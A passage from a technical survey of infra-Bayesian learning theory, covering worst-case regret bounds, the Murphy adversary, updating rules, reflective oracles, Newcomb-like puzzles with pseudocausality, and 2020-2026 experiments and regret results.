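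A learnable class is defined as before, with infra-Bayesian regret in place of ordinary regret. The true environment only has to lie within one of the hypotheses, not be one itself, for the agent to earn at least that hypothesis's guaranteed reward minus the regret.

The agent can still have a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability p(H). An infra-Bayes optimal policy maximizes

Σ p(H) × V(π, H, γ).

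The agent thus averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst within each one. As in the Bayesian case, if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it nonzero probability, the optimal policies learn the class. The prior also limits the regret under each hypothesis. For example, if the average regret over the prior is 0.0001, the regret under a hypothesis with 1% prior probability cannot exceed 0.01.

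### Even and odd bits

Suppose an agent guesses the bits of a sequence one at a time and earns 1 for each correct guess. Under one hypothesis, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to zeros in the even positions.

The best policy under this hypothesis guesses 0 on the even bits and tosses a coin for the odd ones. Murphy knows that the agent will toss a coin but not how it will land, so the agent gets half of the odd bits right on average, and its guaranteed reward is about 0.75 per guess. In the 2020 theory, any coin is part of the environment, so the agent can rely on it only if the hypothesis makes it fair. An agent with no reliable coin can count only on the even bits, for a reward of about 0.5.

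Now suppose the agent doesn't know the rule for the even bits. Its three hypotheses are that they are all 0, that they are all 1, and that they can be anything. The odd bits are unconstrained in each case. The agent tosses a coin for every odd bit. On the even bits it guesses 0 until it is wrong. It then guesses 1 as long as every even bit so far has been 1, and otherwise tosses a coin.

If the even bits are all 0, the agent loses nothing by not knowing this. If they are all 1, it makes one mistake. If they can be anything, Murphy can cause at most two mistakes before the agent starts tossing a coin, and each loses the agent half a point compared with tossing a coin from the start. The total loss is therefore at most one point, so the average regret is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 with γ = 0.99. The class is learnable even though the odd bits may come from a process far more complex than the agent.

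Ordinary regret bounds do not give this protection. Suppose a learner has low regret under every complete hypothesis in its class, but the odd bits come from a source too complex for the class. The learner could still have a fault that makes it guess 1 on every even bit for as long as the odd bits match this source. Under every hypothesis in the class, the odd bits soon stop matching the source, so the fault adds almost no regret. But Murphy can choose any odd bits, including those that trigger the fault. The learner would then average 0.25 instead of 0.75, so low infra-Bayesian regret rules the fault out.

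The guarantee concerns total reward, so it does not ensure the agent learns the rule for the even bits. An agent that somehow got all the odd bits right and only half of the even ones would also average 0.75. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster does eventually predict the even bits correctly. The weaker guarantee can be reasonable for an agent that acts, because in some environments guessing wrong on purpose might make later bits easier to guess.

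### Updating without abandoning the plan

A Bayesian agent can plan every response in advance or update as it goes, and both methods lead to the same actions. With credal sets, the two methods can lead to different actions if the agent updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes's rule to every distribution in the set. Appel and Kosoy illustrated this with two environments in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails".

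- In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Murphy picks the environment, and the agent does not randomize. Before the toss, the agent's best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. That plan has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. If the agent plans to name the side it sees, the worst case is 0.25.

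Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately and ignores the tails branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to stick to its plan. The agent can fix this by keeping track of the reward it expected from the branch that did not happen. It would have said "tails" after tails, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

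| Answer after heads | Tails branch | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | Ignored | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails" | Ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads" | Counted | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | Counted | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Counting the tails branch makes the agent prefer to say "tails" again. The right answer after heads also depends on what the agent would have said after tails. If it would have said "heads", the tails branch contributes 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and "heads" becomes the better answer after heads.

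To carry this information, the theory replaces each probability distribution μ with a pair (λμ, b). The number λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value already settled. The pair gives a reward f the value λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL is the part of μ in which L happens, and g is the reward from the agent's policy over the whole history. The last term adds the expected reward from the branches without L to b. The agent then rescales all the pairs together, which does not change its ranking of actions. In the example, COPY starts with weight 1 and b = 0, and after heads it has weight 0.5 and b = 0.5.

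Appel and Kosoy call the resulting sets of pairs infradistributions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical terms. The main novelty was combining it with reinforcement learning.

For tiling, this consistency means an agent has no reason to prevent its later self from updating, since the later self will follow the original plan. But the later self has the same hypotheses and goal, so the result does not extend to a new agent that thinks differently.

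### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Researchers can also try to make exact models of other agents possible, rather than give up on them. Game theorists already knew irreflexivity as the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player to give some probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. Those strategies are best responses to beliefs about the other players, so the class of strategies that the players consider must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

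Small classes can do this. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed turn, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also includes the version with no fixed turn, which never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about this class is also in the class. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, some best responses fall outside the class.

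Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the relevant best responses. Their players use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself calls the oracle. A program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, half the time each way. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, for which the rules allow either answer. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, but one can approximate it ever more closely without determining how close the approximation is.

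Leike and colleagues showed that because an unknown environment may contain traps, Bayes-optimal players may avoid risky actions forever and never learn to act well, whereas players that use posterior sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium. Their paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game but not one another's strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

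A simple game illustrates Kosoy's objection that the agents need a shared oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails and win only if they match. One reflective oracle can lead both to choose heads, and another can lead both to choose tails. If Alice consults the first and Bob the second, Alice expects Bob to choose heads, but he chooses tails. A parent could avoid this by giving its own oracle to its successor, but it could then ask the oracle what the successor will do. The successor would no longer be unpredictable, so this doesn't explain how to reason about an unpredictable successor, which is the problem of Vingean reflection.

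### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changed the hypotheses to describe whole universes, each of which includes the agent as well as its environment. Its embedded Bayesian agents predict their own actions along with their observations, and learn about themselves as they learn about everything else.

Its choices can therefore be evidence about other agents. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to act as it does, so each cooperates. Unlike FairBot, the agent does not need to read the other's code. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a prior that favors simple universes also favors universes that contain similar agents, because a single short program can describe several of them.

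This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which also recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Meulemans and colleagues accept evidential reasoning as rational for an agent that is part of its world, so they might not share the updateless aim of refusing to pay.

Self-predicting agents still need a grain of truth, meaning that their predictions converge only if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to ensure this for a class that contains all computable universes. Infra-Bayesian agents have a weaker requirement, that one of their hypotheses allows the true environment, but they get only that hypothesis's worst-case guarantee.

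### Is Murphy too pessimistic?

An agent that plans for Murphy might pass up almost every opportunity, including safe ones, just as a person who assumed the worst about everything unknown would never cross a road.

The reply is that Murphy has to obey the true hypotheses, and the agent can learn more restrictive ones. Suppose each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before. If a hypothesis in the agent's learnable class includes both this fact and the rule for the even bits, the guarantee rises from 0.75 to 0.85. The agent can bet on the odd bits now and then, and stop if it keeps losing. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that, in general, an algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis earns an average reward close to, or above, the highest guarantee that any true hypothesis provides. Assuming the best case instead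 would give no such lower bound.

This answers the objection when the agent can safely learn which hypotheses are true. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it where learning was dangerous. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the lever with the higher probability of reward also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever that was but let Murphy choose whether the world was risky, whereas the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to that too.

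| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent, correct prior | Bayesian agent, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | Not reported |

The figures are median total regrets, measured against the best policy for the actual world. The agent with the wrong prior assigned only 1% probability to risky worlds, and kept pulling the dangerous lever. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, equal to the regret from pulling the worse lever 99 times.

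Pulling the better-paying lever gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so caution is worthwhile for a single pull if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A designer who is confident that the chance is lower does better with a Bayesian agent, while one who has no idea what the chance is has a good reason to prefer an agent that plans against Murphy.

Aryal and colleagues put the safe and risky worlds into a single hypothesis, so the infra-Bayesian agent did not learn that its world was safe. Murphy could always choose the risky world, so the agent avoided the lever that might have shown it was in the safe one. It had almost no regret by the infra-Bayesian standard. If Aryal and colleagues had instead used two hypotheses with probabilities, the agent would have weighed the danger as a Bayesian does, and a wrong prior could have misled it in the same way.

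A designer faces the same choice when an agent considers building a successor. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per turn, and a successor would earn 1 by the agent's standard if it shared the agent's goal and 0 if it did not. If a single hypothesis allows both kinds of successor, the worst case of handing over control is 0, so the agent never does it, however capable the successor is. If the agent has a separate hypothesis for each kind and gives probability 0.9 to the good one, it hands over control and expects 0.9. The infra-Bayesian framework can represent either attitude, but it doesn't supply the evidence for the 0.9.

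## Newcomb-like puzzles as infra-Bayesian hypotheses, 2020 to 2026

A predictor that simulates an agent is as hard for the agent to model as a smarter successor. To handle this, Kosoy and Appel let Murphy, an imagined opponent who picks the worst case a hypothesis allows, choose the prediction. With one extra rule, this turns many Newcomb-like puzzles into hypotheses that an agent could learn over repeated rounds. Ordinary learners already do well in some of these puzzles without it.

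### What ordinary learners get right and wrong

In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking only box B earns $990,000 on average and taking both boxes earns $11,000. A learner that keeps a running average of the payoff from each action soon takes only B. According to Kosoy, this happens because, in the learner's data, the choice looks like a cause of the money. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified standard learning algorithms on a robot's version of Newcomb's problem and on the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility.

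Repeated counterfactual mugging is harder. The agent has a choice only when the coin lands tails. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing in that round, so a learner that compares the results of its actions learns to refuse. The $10,000 prizes come after heads, when the agent makes no choice that could be credited for them. It therefore averages $0 per round instead of $4,950.

In repeated XOR blackmail, the learner learns to pay because the house has no termites whenever it gets the letter and pays, and has them whenever it gets the letter and refuses. But always paying loses more on average than always refusing. Suppose termites strike in 1% of rounds. An agent that always refuses loses an average of $10,000 per round, all of it to termites. An agent that always pays has just as many termites and also pays $1,000 in the other 99% of rounds, so it loses an average of $10,990.

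### Predictors that read the policy

Even Newcomb's problem becomes difficult if the predictor forecasts the agent's probabilities instead of its action. This is realistic for software, since an AI can choose at random while anyone who has its code can work out the odds. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners in such policy-dependent environments in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). One of their examples is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day and finds that careful days go better. If the whole fleet then drives carefully and other drivers know it, those drivers cut in front of the cars more often, and careful driving does worse than it did when the style was chosen at random.

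In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only box B with probability p finds it full with probability p. A full box B is worth 10, and the other box adds 5.

- Taking one box earns 10p on average.
- Taking both earns 10p + 5.
- The policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that nearly always takes one box and occasionally tries both gets about 15 when it takes both and about 10 when it takes one, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor responds, and the learner ends up earning 5.

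Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered learners that estimate a value for each action, eventually choose the actions with the highest estimates, and have accurate estimates for whatever policy they settle on. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck taking one box and do better, because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

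Some learners never settle on a policy. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes there. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. A learner that always takes the action it estimates to be best, apart from rare experiments, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge to this policy. Other learners choose randomly, giving higher probability to actions they estimate to be better, and gradually reduce the randomness. In simulations of a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, these learners reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced the randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which learners of this type almost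 surely fail to converge to any policy.

These results are compatible with Kosoy's claim about the repeated Newcomb problem. The puzzle is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably.

A learner could also avoid the difficulty by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. It would try "always take one box" for a while, then "always take both", and keep the better one. This works for small puzzles, but ten situations with two actions each give 1,024 policies to try. Kosoy accepts that blind trial and error over policies can succeed, but objects that an intelligent agent should be able to exploit regularities in how the predictor behaves.

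### Kosoy's first attempt

Kosoy had a partial solution before infra-Bayesianism. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy applied incomplete models to repeated XOR blackmail. Two such models fit everything the agent can observe:

- Termites strike in 1% of rounds, whatever the agent's policy. The model leaves open when letters arrive.
- If the agent gets a letter and pays, there are no termites. This model also leaves open when letters arrive.

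The first model guarantees the agent an average loss of no more than $10,000, because the agent can refuse every demand. The second guarantees almost nothing, because it allows a world in which no letter ever comes and every house has termites, for a loss of $1,000,000 per round. An agent with low regret under both models has to do about as well as the better guarantee. Always paying loses $990 more per round than that guarantee, so the agent has to refuse at least most of the time. It can do this without deciding which model describes the real causes.

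None of Kosoy's models could express counterfactual mugging, in which the prize after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. Kosoy also doubted that an agent could discover this dependence from experience, and suggested letting it make binding commitments and observe their effects. Demski worried that an agent would commit to something foolish before it knew much about the world. Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire.

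### Letting Murphy make the prediction

The 2020 theory manages without commitments. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, part of the series that introduced infra-Bayesianism, converts a policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary ones:

1. For each policy the agent might have, write down an environment in which the predictor expects that policy and acts accordingly.
2. Add a rule that if the agent ever does something other than what the predictor expected, it gets an infinite reward. Appel and Kosoy call this outcome Nirvana.
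3. Put all these environments into one hypothesis and let Murphy choose among them.

Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, and so avoids any environment in which the agent has a chance of proving the predictor wrong. If every mistake has some chance of being exposed, only the environment with the correct forecast is left. The real predictor does not make such mistakes, so in practice the agent never reaches Nirvana and no observation contradicts the hypothesis.

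For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects "only B" | Predictor expects "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only B. A predictor that is right 99% of the time can be modeled by having each environment put the wrong contents in box B with probability 1%. The worst-case expected payoffs are then $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

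In counterfactual mugging, the update rule also matters, because the agent has to keep to its plan after seeing the coin. Before the toss, the worst-case expected payoff is $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for refusing. If the coin lands tails, the update rule keeps the heads branch's contribution as a fixed amount, which is half of $10,000, or $5,000, in the environment where the predictor expects payment. The tails branch keeps its weight of one half, so paying $100 now counts as a loss of $50.

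| Response to tails | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent still pays. If it had applied Bayes's rule to each environment separately and discarded the heads branch, the finite entries would have been −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it would have refused.

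In the repeated puzzle, an agent with low regret under this hypothesis earns close to $4,950 per round. An agent that always refuses earns nothing, so it can't have low regret. Kosoy told AXRP that this generalizes to any repeated finite puzzle with a predictor that can foresee the agent's action in every branch. If the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis and the puzzle meets a condition called pseudocausality, the agent's payoff converges to that of UDT.

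An infinite reward is awkward in a theory that otherwise keeps rewards between 0 and 1. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* considers replacing it with the maximum reward of 1 forever, which simplifies the mathematics but is sometimes too weak. If a wrong forecast is detected only once in a thousand cases, Nirvana adds at most 0.001 to the agent's expected reward. Murphy will then choose the wrong forecast whenever it otherwise lowers the agent's expected reward by more than that.

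Kosoy later preferred to say that a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of possible outcomes, meaning that it cannot happen. The empty set also explains the infinite reward, since mathematicians define the minimum over an empty set as infinity.

### Pseudocausality and the transparent boxes

The encoding fails if the predictor can be wrong with no chance of the error being exposed. To state the condition exactly, let Θ(π) be the set of probability distributions over histories that Murphy can choose when the agent's policy is π.

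**Pseudocausality** means that if μ is in Θ(π), and π′ acts exactly as π does in every history that has positive probability under μ, then μ is also in Θ(π′).

The condition is that the outcome cannot depend on what a policy would do in situations it has no chance of reaching. Counterfactual mugging satisfies it because tails comes up half the time. XOR blackmail does too, because any mistaken forecast about the letter has at least a 1% chance of leading to a letter that exposes the mistake.

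Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates it. The predictor fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. If it predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves B empty, and the agent never faces the choice with B full. The table compares two policies that both take $1,000 when B is empty.

| Predictor | Agent's response to a full B | Predictor expects "only B" | Predictor expects "both" | Worst case |
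|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Perfect | Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% error | Take only B | $990,010 | Infinite | $990,010 |
| 1% error | Take both | Infinite | $11,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect predictor, Murphy can pair the better policy with a false forecast at no risk, so the two policies tie at $1,000 and the agent has no reason to choose the one that would really earn a million. If B has the wrong contents 1% of the time, however, an agent that would take only B sometimes finds it full even though the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes. This small chance of an infinite reward is enough to deter Murphy, and the agent again does what UDT recommends.

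The problem depends on whether the forecast is about what the agent does on seeing B full or on seeing it empty. Suppose the predictor fills B only if it expects the agent to take only B on seeing it empty. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent with that policy to do otherwise, it leaves B empty, and the agent then takes only B, which immediately shows that the forecast was false. The encoding therefore works without noise.

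If the environment has no noise, the agent can add its own. Suppose a coin occasionally reverses the agent's intended action. The predictor forecasts the intention before the coin lands, then fills B according to the action implied by the forecast and the coin. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to intend to take both boxes will fill B on the rare rounds when the coin reverses the action. The agent then sees a full box and intends to take only B, which exposes the mistake. Another repair treats the full box as possible but with a probability smaller than any positive number. Kosoy described both repairs as "a little hacky", though learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway.

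A separate condition restricts how far ahead the predictor may look. Its decision to fill B can depend on whether the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not on whether the agent will do so forever. Otherwise, a change of policy in the extremely distant future would make a large difference today. The proof that a best policy exists relies on this restriction.

Kosoy came to think that pseudocausality may be part of what makes a puzzle fair. Nobody expects an agent to succeed in a world that punishes it for being the type of agent it is. Yudkowsky proposed that in a fair puzzle, the outcome should depend only on what the agent does, not on the algorithm that produced the decision. Kosoy's test also excludes puzzles whose outcome depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, on the grounds that a learner cannot handle such puzzles. An agent that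 observes something a hypothesis rules out should discard the hypothesis, whereas UDT would have it keep following the policy that was best under that hypothesis.

This is a good reason to excuse an agent that always takes both boxes and then finds B full. It applies less well to an agent that takes only B when it is full, since that agent sees a full box in every round and never observes anything impossible. Kosoy suspects that general success in such puzzles is provably impossible, but has not proved it.

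### The experiments of 2026

Aryal and colleagues, whose infra-Bayesian agent avoided the lever with the hidden catastrophe, also tested it on Newcomb's problem. The visible box held $1, and the closed one held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. The predictor read the agent's policy and was correct with probability α. Always taking one box earns 10α dollars on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. In averages over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. The same approach gave the best results in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric variant and a coordination game, some of which require the agent to randomize.

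The agent had nothing to learn in these tests, because its model already contained the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on the policy. It used these to calculate the value of each candidate policy, and any agent that compared whole policies using the same model would have made the same choices. Bell and colleagues' learners had the harder task of finding a good policy from rewards alone. Aryal and colleagues did not run CDT or EDT agents on the problem, but argued that CDT would take both boxes and that EDT would take one box for the wrong reason. The tests therefore confirm the decision rule but leave open whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn that it faces a predictor.

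Their other experiments test how agents handle uncertainty rather than predictors. In four ordinary two-lever problems, an infra-Bayesian agent with no worst case to consider behaved identically to a Bayesian one, as expected from the theory. In another test, an unknown process reset the chances of reward at every step, keeping the first lever between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees at least 0.4 per pull and loses at most 0.3 compared with the better lever, whereas pulling the first can lose 0.5. The baselines were easy to beat because they were Bayesian agents certain of one particular pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also have pulled the second lever.

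The hidden catastrophe was a more serious test because its Bayesian agents had a full prior that could be right or wrong. In the mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior ended in catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Posterior sampling barely lowered the rate, to 64.5%. This is evidence that caution helps when the prior is badly wrong, but it has no bearing on Newcomb's problem.

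### Does the encoding assume its answer?

One critic told Kosoy that the infinite reward adds nothing. The theorist marks certain combinations of policy and forecast as impossible and gives them infinite reward, so Murphy never chooses them. The critic argued that deleting those combinations by hand would lead to the same choice, and that in Newcomb's problem an EDT agent that gives zero probability to a wrong forecast would also make that choice. The critic thought the version with transparent boxes exposed the trick, because there the theorist fails to rule out the false forecast and the agent fails as a result.

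Kosoy answered that the infinite reward is a detail, and that the version with impossible outcomes avoids it. Kosoy thought it more important that CDT and EDT ignore learning, so the natural comparison is with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem but not in repeated Newcomb-like games in general. An infra-Bayesian learner converges to the best reward in those games if they are pseudocausal. Kosoy added that this describes what an agent should achieve and is not yet a practical algorithm.

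The critic is right about any single table. Once the impossible cells are gone, the agent chooses among the payoffs that UDT would compare, and the theorist supplied the assumption that the predictor is accurate. The encoding contributes more in counterfactual mugging, where the update rule makes the agent keep to its policy after tails, which an EDT agent would not do. Later work on the theory also makes the infinite reward look less arbitrary. It follows automatically when a theorist takes a hypothesis about the whole universe, including the agent's policy, and converts it in the most obvious way into a hypothesis about what the agent will observe.

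Kosoy's reply succeeds to the extent that a learner can find the right hypothesis among many others. The convergence result assumes that this hypothesis is in the prior. The 2026 experiments did not attempt a more convincing demonstration, which would start an agent with a broad set of hypotheses, few of them about predictors, and show that it learns to pay in repeated counterfactual mugging in a reasonable number of rounds.

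### What repetition removes

Repetition lets an agent learn about the predictor, but it also changes the problem. An agent that pays $100 in repeated counterfactual mugging gets its money back many times over in later rounds. In Nesov's puzzle, the coin has landed and the agent will never meet the predictor again, so it is hard to say why it should still pay. An infra-Bayesian agent does pay there if its designer has given it the right hypothesis, but then the designer has supplied knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

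Demski raised a related problem in the 2019 discussion. Suppose the predictor is much weaker than the agent and learns from its past choices, in the simplest case by expecting the agent to repeat its last one. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round. A patient agent takes only B, and with these payoffs even a very impatient one does. But in the last round the agent has no future reward to lose, so it takes both. If the predictor can foresee this, it leaves B empty in that round whatever the agent did before. The agent then has no future reward to lose in the second-to-last round either, and the reasoning can continue backwards through many rounds. Demski thought that an agent that predictably took one box throughout would do better, and that a good theory should count the difference as regret.

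Kosoy replied that an agent that cares little about the future gets what it wants by taking both boxes. In any case, learning theory studies agents patient enough to have time to learn. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that a weak predictor would be right in the first round, before the agent had any experience with that predictor or similar ones.

They came closer to agreement on a predictor that reads the agent's code but has less computing power. Demski suggested that the agent could make its decision early, while its reasoning was still simple enough for the predictor to follow. Kosoy showed how an agent that can run programs might learn to do this. The predictor simulates the agent at the start of each round, and succeeds only if the agent runs no program that needs too much computation for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it runs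 no such program and takes only B, B will be full. If the agent has no way to exploit the predictor, this hypothesis guarantees the best payoff available, so the agent learns to limit its own computation.

Several puzzles remain unsolved, including the transparent-box puzzle with a perfect predictor, which needs one of the repairs or a different theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses also cover computations, may be such a theory. Kosoy expects a physicalist agent to take one box in the repeated transparent puzzle, but not to follow UDT in every problem. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills B only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. The physicalist agent might take both, because it regards a version of itself that pressed the other button as someone else, whose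 choices it cannot predict.

Predictors that read probabilities are also difficult. In 2019 Kosoy thought that an incomplete model could describe such a predictor, but that the model would be complex and hard to learn. Kosoy was most worried at the time about cooperation between agents that reason alike. Demski wanted a learning algorithm that reaches efficient outcomes with copies of itself, while Kosoy was not sure that good agents should have to do so. The problem is especially hard when the learner meets many different agents, only once each, and each reveals its source code. The learner then has to use all the encounters together to learn how to predict an agent's actions from its code.

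## How strong the infra-Bayesian regret bounds are, 2020 to 2026

A class is learnable if average regret goes to zero in the limit. This definition sets no bound on the rounds of play or computing time needed to learn to deal with a predictor. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 tutorial series, extends this and other definitions from ordinary reinforcement learning to credal sets. Its basic results also concern the limit.

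Two of the limit results are broad. The agent can always learn when there are finitely many levers, each with a fixed credal set of outcomes. It mostly pulls the lever with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. The agent can also learn when the world has finitely many hidden states, if it can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, which rules out traps.

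A single regret rate can rarely cover every hypothesis equally unless something limits how complex the hypotheses are, so the bounds below depend on the problem's size, measured by its states, actions or parameters. They omit constants and logarithmic factors except where the text gives them.

### Games against a hidden opponent

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian et al., 2020) studies a learner that plays a game in episodes of L steps. At each step, the learner and an opponent act simultaneously, and their actions determine the reward and the next state. The learner sees the state and the reward but never the opponent's action, and it does not know the rules. The opponent can change its policy between episodes.

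Tian and colleagues measured regret against the minimax value, the most that a player who knew the rules could guarantee against any opponent. This is infra-Bayesian regret with the opponent as Murphy. They did not use the fixed policy that would have done best against the opponent's actual play, because no learner can approach that standard without a number of episodes that grows exponentially with L, even with unlimited computing power.

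With S states, A actions and T episodes of L steps each, the bound on total regret is about L²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Cutting the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes. The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. The algorithm is efficient because it keeps a small separate learner for each state and step.

In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy called the regret analysis by Tian and colleagues the most interesting infra-Bayesian one before 2024, although they were studying zero-sum games and did not present it as infra-Bayesian.

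### A dial with an unknown offset

Kosoy's 2024 thesis dropped the states and allowed infinitely many levers. Its bound's two main assumptions are that the hypotheses depend linearly on a limited number of parameters and that each credal set is flat, meaning that it contains all the distributions that satisfy certain linear equations.

A medical example shows what such a hypothesis can leave open. Each month a doctor chooses doses of several drugs, and the patient may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies show how the doses affect A, apart from a constant that differs between patients. They also show how likely C is given the presence or absence of A and B. Nobody understands B, so the hypothesis leaves its probability to Murphy.

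Another of Kosoy's examples amounts to a dial with an unknown offset. On each turn the agent sets the dial, then a red, green or blue light comes on, and blue earns 1. Each setting imposes one linear relation on the probabilities of the three colors, and probabilities of 1/3 each satisfy all these relations. The best setting fixes the probability of blue at 1/3. At 30° from it in one direction, the relation is that red and blue are equally likely, so Murphy can give both probability 0 and always show green.

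| Distance from the best setting | Guaranteed probability of blue |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.33 |
| 10° | 0.26 |
| 20° | 0.16 |
| 30° to 90° | 0 |

The agent knows this pattern but not where the best setting is. Suppose it starts at a setting where red and blue are equally likely, and Murphy gives each a probability of 20%. After 300 turns, the agent has seen about 60 red, 180 green and 60 blue lights, and has lost about 40 points compared with the best setting. But it can infer one relation from the counts, and work out the offset from that relation.

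Murphy can hide the offset only by keeping all three chances close to 1/3, and then the agent earns nearly as much as it would at the best setting. If the chance of blue is below 1/3 by a small amount s, the agent needs roughly 1/s² turns to notice and loses about 1/s points in the meantime. Over T turns, the most damaging shortfall is therefore about 1/√T, and the total loss is about √T, or roughly 100 points in 10,000 turns and 1,000 in a million.

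Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It optimistically picks the hypothesis with the highest worst-case reward and pulls the best lever under that hypothesis. If the reward is at least as high as the hypothesis guarantees, the agent incurs no regret. Otherwise, the agent eventually gathers enough data to discard the hypothesis.

When there are finitely many possible outcomes, total regret is at most about

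Z² × (R / sine) × √(WT).

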